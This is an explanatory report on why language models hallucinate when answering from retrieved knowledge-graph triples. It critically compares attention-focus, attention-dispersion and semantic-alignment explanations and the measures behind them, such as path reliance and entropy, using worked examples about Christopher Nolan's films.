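# Dispersed and focused attention as causes of hallucination when language models answer from knowledge graphs

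## How a language model answers from a retrieved knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a film and its director. Many question-answering systems look up the relevant part of such a graph and pass it to a large language model as text, but the model sometimes answers wrongly even when the right facts are in its prompt. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, focuses too narrowly on the short chain of facts between question and answer. Others think that attention spreads over all the facts while the model picks up little of their meaning. A third group thinks the failure happens at a later stage, after attention.

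### From the graph to the answer

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Five triples about two films are enough to show the whole process.

| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inception | directed_by | Christopher Nolan |
| 2 | Inception | release_year | 2010 |
| 3 | Inception | starring | Leonardo DiCaprio |
| 4 | Interstellar | directed_by | Christopher Nolan |
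| 5 | Interstellar | starring | Matthew McConaughey |

"Who directed Inception?" is a one-step question (called "one-hop" in the literature) because triple 1 answers it alone. "Which other film did the director of Inception make?" takes two steps. Triple 1 leads from Inception to Nolan, and triple 4, read backwards, leads from Nolan to Interstellar. Path triples are the triples on the shortest route from whatever the question names to the correct answer, so the first question has one and the second has two. The remaining triples are true and related, but neither answer depends on them.

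A real graph holds far more facts than a prompt can, so the system first selects some. *STEM* (2026), a paper on graph retrieval, formalizes this step in the usual way. The system takes a graph G and a question Q and extracts a smaller graph G′, the retrieved subgraph, which the model uses as evidence. The simplest method in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) converts the question and every triple into vectors, ranks the triples by their similarity to the question, and writes the top few into the prompt. Because this method scores each triple separately, it may not keep both triples in a two-step path.

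Studying how a model reads the facts requires ruling out retrieval errors. Two papers from one group do this: Li, Han and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, and Li, Han and colleagues (2026), *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*. They are the only direct comparison of focused and dispersed attention in this setting. Both use MetaQA, a set of questions about films, and both use the known correct answer to build each subgraph. They collect every triple on the shortest paths between question and answer, searching up to three steps deep. They then add neighbouring triples in order of a score, with 3 points for touching anything on the path, 2 for touching something the question names and 2 for touching an answer, until the list reaches 20. For "Who directed Inception?", triples 2, 3 and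 4 would each score 5, while triple 5 touches nothing on the path and stays out. If a question has too few neighbouring facts, the 2025 version fills the list by repeating triples it already has. The result, called an oracle subgraph, always contains a route to the answer, so retrieval errors cannot explain a wrong answer.

Next the system converts the subgraph to text. Li and colleagues write each triple as a plain string of subject, relation and object, so triple 1 becomes "Inception directed_by Christopher Nolan". The text doesn't show the graph's structure explicitly. Triples 1 and 4 share a node, but the model has to recover that connection from the same name appearing on two lines.

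The strings go into a fixed prompt together with the question and an instruction to return only the answer entities, each after the prefix "ans:". A correct reply to the first question is "ans: Christopher Nolan". The prefix also marks which words are the answer, so the researchers know where to measure attention from.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six commercial models on 125 questions, varying which triples the prompt included, their syntax, their order and the accompanying instruction. Syntax and order had no measurable effect on multi-step questions, but including the triples that lead to the answer had a large effect. When Canedo replaced the correct subgraph with an unrelated one, F1 (a 0-to-1 score for word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 0.627 to 0.231 under a prompt that also let the models use their own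 knowledge.

### What happens inside the model

The models in this dispute are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part adds its output to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step roughly like this, where h is a token's vector:

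h′ = h + attention(h)

h(next layer) = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

The residual stream is the running total of a token's starting vector and everything the layers have added to it so far. The model computes its next word from the final total.

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. For a given token, a head compares that token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of the token itself and every earlier one, which yields one raw score s per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

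weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Every weight is positive and the weights sum to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that each line of the film graph is a single token and the prompt contains nothing else. If a head scores triple 1 at 2 and the other four at 0 just before the model writes the director's name, triple 1 gets a weight of 0.65 and the others just under 0.09 each. Raising the score of triple 1 would shrink the other four weights even if their scores stayed the same. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head also cannot give every token a weight of zero, even when none of them is useful.

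What a head contributes to the answer depends on the tokens' "value" vectors as well as the attention weights. The head computes the weighted sum of these vectors, applies one more linear transformation, and adds the result to the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the head as two units, one determining where it attends and the other what it transmits. A token with a weight of 0.65 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. A token's vector in the upper layers already contains information that earlier layers brought in from other tokens, so attention to the word "Nolan" may transmit more than the name.

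The feed-forward network works on one token at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that it behaves like a store of learned patterns. The first half detects patterns in the incoming vector, and the second half adds the content associated with those patterns. Barez and colleagues describe attention mainly as routing and the feed-forward layers as a place where models often retrieve facts, but they warn that such accounts can capture one pathway and miss others.

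Those stored facts are part of the model's parametric memory, which is what it learned in training rather than from the prompt. A model trained on web text has almost certainly learned who directed Inception. If it answers "Christopher Nolan", we can't tell from the answer alone whether triple 1 influenced it. Canedo measured the effect of memory alone by testing the six models with no facts in the prompt. They scored an F1 of 0.299 when free to use their own knowledge, and 0.035 when instructed to use only the provided facts.

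The first two explanations concern the attention weights, which might concentrate on the path triples or scatter across the whole subgraph. The third concerns what happens to the content afterwards. Even if the weights are reasonable, the residual stream may end up closer to parametric memory than to the triples. Li and colleagues built a path reliance measure for the attention weights and a semantic alignment score (SAS) for the internal vectors.

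### False answers and unsupported answers

"Hallucination" can mean that an answer is false or that the facts the model received don't support it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its answer is true but contradicts the prompt. Researchers who work on summarising documents would call that a hallucination, but those who test general knowledge would not.

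In the film graph, too, an answer can be true but unsupported. A model asked which other film the director of Inception made might answer "Dunkirk". Nolan did direct Dunkirk, but the graph has no triple about it. If triple 2 wrongly gave the year as 2011, the answer "2011" would be supported but false, and "2010" would be true but contradict the graph. Liu and colleagues conclude that any definition has to state which source takes precedence in a conflict.

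Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define a formal test for each of the two faults. Under the support test, an answer fails if the reference does not back even one of its claims. Under the truth test, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual error. With the triples as the reference and Interstellar nowhere denied, the answer "Dunkirk" fails the support test but passes the truth test. On 900 answers that people had labelled for truth, most of the automatic graders agreed better with the human labels when prompted to judge truth rather than support. However, Valjakka and colleagues note that support is often the intended standard for tasks with supplied evidence. Support is also the relevant standard in this report, which defines a hallucination as an answer that the retrieved facts do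 not support or that contradicts them.

Few experiments apply that standard directly. Li and colleagues compare each answer with the listed correct answer and label it non-hallucinated if it matches exactly or has an F1 of at least 0.3. Under this rule, "Dunkirk" would count as a hallucination, but "Jonathan Nolan" would pass as the director of Inception because one of the two words matches, giving an F1 of 0.5. A correct answer that came entirely from parametric memory would also pass.

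### How often models hallucinate with the facts in the prompt

In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that combine a language model with a knowledge graph (Readi, Think-on-Graph and StructGPT) on three question sets (GrailQA, WebQSP and QALD-10). Two annotators independently labelled the responses by hand, and a third expert settled their disagreements. On average, 29.65% of the responses contained a hallucination.

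By their definition, a response counts as a hallucination if any statement in it is inconsistent with objective facts or with the text of the retrieved subgraph. The annotators also counted unsupported statements, and checked facts against sources such as Wikidata when necessary. The 29.65% rate therefore combines both faults. It is unclear how the definition applies to an answer like "Dunkirk", which is supported by objective facts but not by the subgraph.

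In one of their examples of such a failure, the question asks for a business conference that the company PLS Inc sponsors. The retrieved triples in the prompt state that PLS Inc sponsors MarketMakers and that MarketMakers is of the type "Business conference". The model answered "Dealmakers Expo", another event that PLS Inc sponsors, explaining that it "sounds like a business-focused event". It took the sponsorship from the graph but guessed the type of event from the name.

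A larger model makes fewer errors, but it still makes some. With Readi on GrailQA, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 69.18% of the time, and the far larger Qwen3-235B did so 77.03% of the time. Not every error is a hallucination, and these systems do their own retrieval, so the needed fact may sometimes never have reached the prompt.

Li and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from 2023, oracle subgraphs that always contained a path to the answer, so a missing path cannot explain its hallucinations. They sorted the model's answers into four groups using measures of its internals. Hallucination rates across the groups ranged from 5.0% to 22.2% on one-step film questions and from 14.84% to 54.40% on two-step questions.

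Evidence on newer models is harder to interpret. Canedo's experiments used six, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given the correct subgraph, they averaged an F1 of 0.579 under the strict instruction and 0.627 under the permissive one. But the correct answer was missing from 33 of the 125 subgraphs, and F1 also penalises incomplete lists and odd formatting. On the question set where 76 of 82 subgraphs contained the answer, the average was 0.710. Some of the remaining gap is probably hallucination, but the scores don't measure how much. No one outside the companies can inspect these models' attention weights, so the work on causes relies on small open models.

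Zhu and colleagues also used their labels to train and test automatic hallucination detectors. The usual measure of a detector is AUC, the probability that it rates a random hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a random correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

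## How focus, dispersion and semantic alignment are measured

Researchers who disagree about focused and dispersed attention don't always measure the same thing. Li and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the path triples, and they call attention broad when little does. Other researchers use attention entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its attention, regardless of which tokens receive it. The same attention can be broad by one measure and focused by the other, and Li and colleagues did not report entropy. Their semantic alignment score (SAS) measures a later stage by comparing the model's internal vectors with the triples.

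### Path reliance

Suppose a model is about to write "Nolan" in answer to "Who directed Inception?". For one attention head in one layer, let P be the sum of its attention weights on the tokens of triple 1, the only path triple, and let N be the sum of its weights on all the other tokens. P − N is positive if the path triple gets more attention than all the other tokens combined.

Li and colleagues average this difference over every layer, head and answer token:

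path reliance = 1/(L × H × n) × Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ (Pₗₕᵢ − Nₗₕᵢ)

The sums run over the L layers (l), the H heads in each layer (h) and the n answer tokens after the prefix "ans:" (i). Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a three-token answer produces 3,072 differences, which all count equally. Li and colleagues called the result the Path Reliance Degree (PRD) in 2025 and renamed it Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR) in 2026 without changing the formula.

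The formula can be simplified. A head's weights sum to 1, so if every token in the input counts as either path or non-path, N equals 1 − P, and

P − N = P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1

The average of P over all layers, heads and answer tokens is the path share. It follows that

path reliance = 2 × path share − 1

Path reliance is −1 when the path gets no attention, 0 when it gets half and 1 when it gets all of it. Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that path and non-path tokens make up the whole input. Under that assumption, path reliance is path share on a different scale.

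The published values are easier to read when converted back to path shares. For Llama-2-7b-chat on one-step MetaQA questions, the median path reliance was 0.727, which is a path share of 86%. Li and colleagues label answers above the median "high" and answers below it "low". Their two low groups averaged 0.701 and 0.707, and their two high groups 0.752 and 0.754. Even in the low groups, where attention is supposedly broad, the path therefore received about 85% of the measured attention, compared with about 88% in the high groups. Li and colleagues' plot of individual answers in the conference version runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.90, so even its lower end corresponds to a path share above 80%.

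These shares are surprisingly high for a whole prompt, because language models often give a lot of attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 64-token texts and found that about 93% of its heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. At that rate, the first token would take at least 0.93 × 0.3 ≈ 0.28 of all attention, so the path triples could get at most 0.72 and path reliance could not exceed 0.44.

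The comparison is rough, since Gu and colleagues also found that fewer heads pass the threshold on longer texts. But the instruction, the question and the earlier answer tokens also receive attention. Li and colleagues may have computed the shares only over the subgraph's tokens. In that case, 0.86 would be the path's share of the attention that reached the triples, and the triples may have received a much smaller part of the total. The relation between path share and path reliance would still hold, because the two shares would again sum to 1.

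Path reliance also depends on the question. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 20 triples of equal length, a question with one path triple gives a path share of 0.05 and a path reliance of −0.9. A question with ten correct answers, each one step away, has ten path triples and gives a path reliance of 0, although the model behaves identically. Li and colleagues report that one-step questions typically have 2 to 4 path triples, so some of the variation in their scores probably comes from the questions.

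On two-step questions, a single average can also hide which part of the path the model attended to. *Knowledge Fusion via Bidirectional Information Aggregation* (2025) gives an example in which one triple places a conference in Dubai, another places Dubai in the UAE, and the question asks for the country. The paper uses the relevance score from its own method, KGA, to track the weight on each triple through the model's 28 layers. The conference triple gets slightly more weight in layers 4 to 7, and the country triple gets much more in layers 8 to 17. From layer 18 on, the weight shifts back and forth. Both triples are on the path, so path share could stay constant throughout. It could also have the same value if the model attended only to the conference triple and missed the country triple, which contains the answer.

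To check whether the order of the triples affects path reliance, Li and colleagues shuffled the non-path triples, left the path triples in place and recomputed the measure. The ranking of the answers changed little, with a Spearman correlation of 0.881 (1 would be an identical ranking). However, this check doesn't cover the position of the path triples. The procedure for building the subgraph puts them first, and if the prompt keeps that order, part of a high path share could come from their position.

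### Attention entropy

Attention entropy ignores the path altogether. For a head with weight wⱼ on token j,

entropy = −Σⱼ wⱼ ln wⱼ

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n tokens have equal weights. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Raising e to the power of the entropy makes it more intuitive, because the result is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

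The five film triples show how entropy and path reliance come apart. Treat each triple as a single token again, with triple 1 as the path triple, and consider three ways a head might allocate its attention. (The zeros in allocation C stand for very small weights.)

| Allocation | Path triple | Other four triples | Path reliance | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
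| A | 0.80 | 0.05 each | 0.6 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.15 each | −0.2 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 on one, 0 on the rest | −0.2 | 0.67 | 2.0 |

B and C have the same path reliance because both put 0.4 on the path triple. But B's entropy is close to the maximum for five triples, which is 1.61 nats, while C is the most concentrated of the three, with the lowest entropy at −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6, or about 0.67 nats.

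Suppose the wrong triple in C is triple 3 and the model answers "Leonardo DiCaprio". A researcher who looked only at path reliance would class this as an error with broad attention, although the head attended narrowly to the wrong triple. Entropy alone would not reliably separate A from C, because the two have similar entropies even though A favours the right triple and C a wrong one. A researcher needs both measures to tell all three cases apart. The "low" groups of Li and colleagues may therefore include answers like both B and C.

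In a real prompt each triple covers several tokens, which raises the entropy. If every triple had eight tokens and the head split its attention evenly among the tokens within each triple, all three entropies would rise by ln 8, about 2.08 nats, and their ranking would stay the same. If the triples differed in length, the ranking could change. The result therefore depends on whether a researcher adds up the weights within each triple before computing the entropy.

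The length of the prompt also affects how dispersed attention is. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the raw attention scores stay within fixed bounds, the weights must approach equality as the number of items grows. In the earlier example, a score of 2 for triple 1 and 0 for four others gave triple 1 a weight of 0.65. With nineteen others also scored 0, its weight falls to 0.28 and the entropy rises from 1.14 to 2.71 nats, even though its score is still 2.

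*DashAttention* (2026), a paper on sparse attention, defines "dispersion" as this growth of entropy with the logarithm of the input length. It also shows that a head restricted to its k highest-scoring tokens avoids dispersion, because its entropy can't exceed ln k. Dividing an entropy by its maximum, ln n, puts prompts of different lengths on a common scale from 0 to 1. The divided value still rises with length, from 0.71 to 0.91 in the example, so a fair comparison needs prompts of similar length.

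Studies also differ in which tokens and layers they measure. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) measures attention entropy only at the last answer token, averaged over heads, in the first, middle and last layers separately. The models read answers supplied by the benchmarks instead of generating their own. On HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a supporting passage, first-layer entropy best separated correct from hallucinated answers in all three models tested. On FEVER, where the models saw claims without a passage, the middle layer worked best for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the last layer for Qwen2.5-7B. A result about attention entropy in one layer may therefore not hold for another layer or for an average over all layers.

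### Variation between layers

In More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the word "dispersion" has yet another meaning. At each step of generation, they average the entropy over the heads of a layer, which gives one value Eₗ per layer. They then take the standard deviation of these values across the layers:

between-layer dispersion = √[ (1/L) × Σₗ (Eₗ − Ē)² ]

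Ē is the mean of the layer values. The idea is that the pattern of attention stays stable from layer to layer when the model reasons soundly, and the entropy fluctuates when its reasoning fails.

Between-layer dispersion measures how much attention entropy varies between layers, not how widely attention is spread. If every layer had allocation B, attention would be broad in all of them, but between-layer dispersion would be 0 because the entropy never changes. If half the layers had B and half had C, the mean entropy would fall to 1.09 nats, while between-layer dispersion would rise to 0.42. More and Pawar also call high entropy within a layer "dispersed" attention, so their paper uses the word in both senses. They tested small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, with no retrieved facts in the prompt. Their between-layer measure is therefore weak evidence on whether a model that spreads its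 attention over many triples is more likely to hallucinate.

### Semantic alignment

To compute SAS, Li and colleagues take the vector hₜ of each answer token t from one of the top layers, just before the model converts it into a word. They also feed each relevant triple to the same model as a short text and average the vectors of its tokens. This gives one vector gᵢ for each triple i. They then compute

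SAS(t) = maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ)

SAS = (1/n) × Σₜ SAS(t)

Cosine similarity, written cos, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions match and 0 when the vectors are at right angles. It can also be negative, but the 2025 version limits the score to between 0 and 1.

Suppose "Christopher Nolan" is two tokens. "Christopher" has a similarity of 0.30 with triple 1 and 0.35 with triple 4, while "Nolan" has 0.45 and 0.40. The highest similarity is 0.35 for "Christopher" and 0.45 for "Nolan", so SAS is their mean, 0.40. For comparison, the median SAS for Llama-2-7b-chat on one-step MetaQA questions was 0.374.

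Because the formula takes the maximum, an answer token can score well by resembling any one triple, even one that isn't on the path. The wrong answer "Leonardo DiCaprio" could score well by resembling triple 3. A high SAS therefore doesn't mean that the answer matches the right fact, and it is disputed whether it shows that the model used any of the facts.

The score also depends on which triples the researchers include. In the appendix to their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues describe the selection as follows:

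1. Start with the path triples and list every entity in them.
2. Add triples from the prompt that contain at least one of those entities.
3. Keep an added triple only if its relation is on a preset list of informative ones, such as "directed_by" or "genre".
4. Allow at most three added triples per entity, and cut the whole set at 20.

For "Who directed Inception?", the candidates are again triples 2, 3 and 4. Triple 4 passes the relation filter because its relation is "directed_by". Triple 2 passes only if "release_year" is on the list, and triple 3 only if "starring" is. If "starring" is missing, the filter excludes the triple that "Leonardo DiCaprio" most resembles. The main text of the same paper doesn't mention the relation filter and gives a simpler rule, which is also used to fill the prompt. To repeat the experiment, one would need to know which rule produced the published scores.

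### Dependence on the correct answer

Li and colleagues can identify the path triples only because they know the correct answer. Path reliance uses these triples directly, and SAS uses them as the starting point for its selection. A deployed system doesn't have the correct answer, so it can compute neither measure. The introduction to the 2025 paper states that the detector Li and colleagues built from these measures works "without requiring any labeled answers", but the paper's own definitions contradict this. Researchers can use the measures to study errors on a benchmark, but they would need a substitute for the correct answer to flag errors in a deployed system.

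Using the path to the model's own answer would change what path reliance means. If the model answers "Leonardo DiCaprio", that path is triple 3. Allocation C, with 0.6 on that triple, would then have a path reliance of 0.2 instead of −0.2. If the model answers "Dunkirk", which is not in the graph, there is no path to measure.

Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem because their detector, LUCID, doesn't use a path. For each entity and relation in the retrieved subgraph, they average the attention from the response tokens to its tokens, separately for each head in each layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, so each entity has 784 averages. Each relation also has 784, plus a score for how similar it is to the question. A graph neural network, which passes information along a graph's links, converts the averages and similarity scores into a probability of hallucination.

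Training LUCID requires responses that people have labelled as hallucinated or not. Once trained, it needs only the question, the subgraph, the response and the model's attention weights. Its output is a single probability, which doesn't show whether the model's attention was too narrow, too broad or on the wrong triple.

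## The view that fixing on a short path causes hallucination

Li and colleagues start from the idea that a model can settle on an answer too quickly by concentrating its attention on a few triples that link the question to a plausible answer. In their account, these triples may trigger a candidate answer through associations learned in training, but they often lack the relational constraints needed to verify it. The surrounding triples supply those constraints, so a model that neglects them writes a fluent answer without verifying it, and the answer may be wrong. On this view, hallucinated answers should have higher path reliance than correct ones.

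In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues add that attention tends to settle on "salient or frequently seen triples" even when the prompt contains a complete path. They cite *LLMs hallucinate graphs too* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2024) for this claim, but that study didn't measure attention, and its prompts contained no triples. Le Merrer and Tredan asked 21 models to reproduce Zachary's karate club, a social network with 34 nodes, from memory, and none got it exactly right.

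### The 2023 study of semantic shortcuts

The inspiration for path reliance came from *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*, by a different group (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). One of the paper's examples asks which person both produced *Gardener of Eden* and starred in *J. Edgar*. A model could find Leonardo DiCaprio by comparing the first film's producers with the second film's cast. It could also give his name only because the name often appears near both titles in its training text.

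To separate these possibilities, Li, Zhou and colleagues replaced "J. Edgar" with "Film B" and described Film B through its producer and production company. They could then replace the company's name with a description too, and so on for up to five layers. Only the entity at the end of the chain keeps its name, so the solver has to start there and work back. GPT-3.5 answered DiCaprio in the one-layer version but Adam Sandler in the three-layer version, perhaps because "Eden" is associated with "Adam".

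The resulting dataset, EUREQA, has 2,991 questions built from DBpedia, a knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia. In the "easy" questions, a single clue in each layer is enough to identify the hidden entity, while in the "hard" ones the solver must combine two clues. The researchers kept only questions whose facts ChatGPT confirmed when asked about them one by one, so that few errors would come from missing knowledge.

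With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 76.0% of the hard one-layer questions correctly and 61.9% of the hard five-layer ones. Most of the drop came with the second layer, where it scored 63.7%. On easy five-layer questions it scored 81.8%. Two doctoral students who could search DBpedia averaged 95% on 50 hard five-layer questions.

The main evidence for shortcuts is a correlation between GPT-4's accuracy and the similarity of names. Li, Zhou and colleagues used a separate language model to score how similar the correct answer's name was to the names in the question, and GPT-4 was more accurate when the similarity was high. They took this as a sign that it was following associations instead of the chain, but questions with closely related names could be easier for other reasons. They also read 20 of GPT-4's wrong answers and found a plausible but false intermediate step in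 80% of them. In one case, the model identified "the founder of a rocket company" as Elon Musk when the correct person was Jeff Bezos.

One of their tests resembles answering from a retrieved subgraph. They added DBpedia facts about the named entities to the prompts for 300 hard five-layer questions. Each retrieved list had at most 20 candidates and always included the right one. The facts did little to help GPT-4 follow the chain, since it scored 62.0% with them and 61.9% without them.

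None of these experiments measured attention. More importantly, a model takes a shortcut in EUREQA when it departs from the chain that leads to the answer, whereas high path reliance, the supposed warning sign, means strong attention to that chain. A model that jumps from "Eden" to "Adam Sandler" has probably given the correct chain too little attention, so its path reliance would be low. The 2023 study is good evidence that models take shortcuts, but it gives no reason to expect high path reliance when they do.

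### Path reliance in correct and hallucinated answers

On one-step MetaQA questions, hallucinated answers from Llama-2-7b-chat had higher average path reliance than correct ones, as Li and colleagues predicted. The difference was small, with the two averages 0.18 standard deviations apart (d = 0.18), but with 5,000 answers even a difference this small is statistically significant (t = −3.31, p < 0.001). If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random hallucinated answer would have higher path reliance than a random correct one about 55% of the time. The correlation between path reliance and the hallucination label had a magnitude of 0.047, so path reliance accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in the labels.

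Li and colleagues found results in the same direction on harder questions and on tables. They turned each table cell into a triple of row, column and value, and treated the triples linking the question to the answer cell as the path.

| Dataset | Mean path reliance, correct | Mean path reliance, hallucinated | Gap in path share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, two-step | 0.701 | 0.793 | 4.6 |
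| MetaQA, three-step | 0.642 | 0.734 | 4.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 0.523 | 0.595 | 3.6 |
| WikiTableQuestions | 0.493 | 0.563 | 3.5 |

The last column converts each difference to path share, which halves it. On two-step questions, for example, the path received 85.1% of the measured attention in correct answers and 89.7% in hallucinated ones. All four differences are statistically significant, but the paper gives no standard deviations, so we can't tell whether the effects are larger than on one-step questions. Two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, also showed higher path reliance in hallucinated answers, though the paper doesn't give their averages.

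The direction is consistent, but long answer lists could raise both path reliance and the hallucination rate even if the model takes no shortcut. Questions with long lists have more path triples, which raises path reliance even if the model spreads its attention evenly. They are also harder to answer completely. If the scoring compares a reply with the whole list, a model that names one correct film out of 12 gets an F1 of about 0.15, assuming one-word titles, and the answer counts as a hallucination. The published tests compare raw averages without adjusting for the number of path triples.

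Another of Li and colleagues' checks fits poorly with the shortcut explanation. They recalculated path reliance after adding neighbouring facts to the path triples, so that attention to the neighbours raised the score instead of lowering it. Hallucinated answers still scored higher, and the measure separated them from other answers about as well as before. Li and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness. But if models hallucinate because they neglect the neighbouring facts, counting those facts as part of the path should have reduced the difference.

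### Whether the surrounding facts can verify an answer

The argument is hardest to apply to one-step questions. For "Who directed Inception?", triple 1 contains the answer. The other triples in the prompt give the film's release year, one of its actors and another film by Nolan, which aren't needed. A model that attends only to triple 1 and copies "Christopher Nolan" has used the prompt correctly.

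The path is also enough to answer almost all MetaQA questions. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict which relations a question asks for, such as "directed_by", and in what order. Following the predicted relations through the graph, without a language model, gave exactly the right answer to 99.9% of 900 questions with one to three steps.

Li and colleagues reply that the surrounding facts "ground and validate the direct connection". Validation matters only if the connection might be wrong, but in their experiments they build the path from the answer the benchmark lists as correct. A model that follows the path to the end without checking anything will therefore still be right by the benchmark's standard.

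The reply is stronger for a deployed system, where the graph may contain errors. Suppose triple 1 wrongly listed Steven Spielberg as the director of Inception. A model could not detect the mistake from the film's release year, its cast, or the fact that Nolan directed Interstellar. To check a link between two entities, a model generally needs a second path between them. It might detect the error if another triple listed Nolan as the film's writer and a third linked Nolan to Spielberg by a relation that ruled out their working together.

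Jwa and colleagues found that at least one fact had such a second route in only 2.6% of their compact contexts for WebQSP, a set of questions written by people. These contexts averaged about 15 facts. With 100 facts per context, the figure was 92.7%. Li and colleagues' film subgraphs have 20 triples, which is much closer to the compact size. Even where second routes existed, they were of little use for finding real mistakes. Jwa and colleagues' check had an AUC of 0.52 on naturally occurring errors, barely better than guessing.

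Another experiment tested models without the surrounding facts. It used CLUTRR, a benchmark of invented family stories in which models must work out how two people are related. Seven open models averaged 53.0% accuracy with all the facts of the story and 56.3% with a compact selection, which was nearly always just the shortest path between the two people. Removing the other facts should have lowered the score if the models needed them as a check. The experiment measured accuracy, not attention, but it suggests that the extra facts distracted the models more than they helped prevent errors.

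Some questions do require facts that lie off the path. For example, the path from Nolan to Inception is triple 1, but answering "Which of Nolan's films came out first?" requires the release years of all his films. *Reward on Path* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the most direct path leads to a newspaper's language but skips the question's condition on where the newspaper circulates. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025) points to questions that are answered by counting links, such as how many spirits are associated with tequila.

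ComplexWebQuestions includes comparisons and superlatives, which a model that attended only to the path could easily get wrong, so the shortcut argument should apply better there than on MetaQA. Yet the gap in average path reliance was smaller on ComplexWebQuestions (0.07) than on two-step MetaQA (0.09). This comparison is rough without standard deviations, but it doesn't support the idea that the missing check is what matters.

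### Real shortcuts on two-step questions

A model that attends to the path can go wrong in more ways when a question takes two steps. For example, when asked "Which other film did the director of Inception make?", it might stop after triple 1 and answer "Christopher Nolan" instead of going on to triple 4.

Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on triple 1 and 0.05 on each of the other four. Its path reliance is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. A head that attends to both steps might put 0.40 on triple 1, 0.40 on triple 4 and the remaining 0.20 elsewhere, for a path reliance of 0.60. The first head scores higher even though it missed the second step. This version of the shortcut argument best fits the two-step results. But path reliance adds together the attention on the two triples, so the published averages can't show whether models stopped halfway.

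A model might also ignore the word "director" and look for any film that shares a person with Inception. Suppose the graph also lists Michael Caine as an actor in both Inception and Interstellar, and Leonardo DiCaprio as an actor in Shutter Island, which Nolan did not direct. Going through Caine gives the correct answer, "Interstellar", by faulty reasoning. The route through Caine is as short as the route through Nolan, so its triples count as path triples and path reliance is high. Going through DiCaprio gives "Shutter Island", which is wrong, and the triples on that route are off the path, so path reliance is low. Ignoring "director" would therefore raise path reliance when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong, the opposite of what Li and colleagues predict.

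Real graphs contain many such routes. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* uses the example of asking which countries border Spain. A short path leads from Spain to the euro to Portugal, which is a correct answer, but sharing a currency has nothing to do with sharing a border. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) describes a question about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The proper route goes from Gregory through his child and grandchild to "saint", but the shortest route goes straight from Gregory to "saint", because he was canonized too.

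In their dataset, only 13% of the triples on the shortest paths for four-step questions were part of the correct reasoning. Some shortcuts are harmless, such as reading a village's country directly instead of through its municipality. But on questions with many steps, high path reliance may partly reflect attention to facts that don't justify the answer. These shortcuts all end at the correct answer, though, so a model that followed one to the end would not be labelled as hallucinating.

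Models can also go wrong by following the wrong chain. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) found that when a prompt contains several two-step chains, models can fall back on guessing among them at random.

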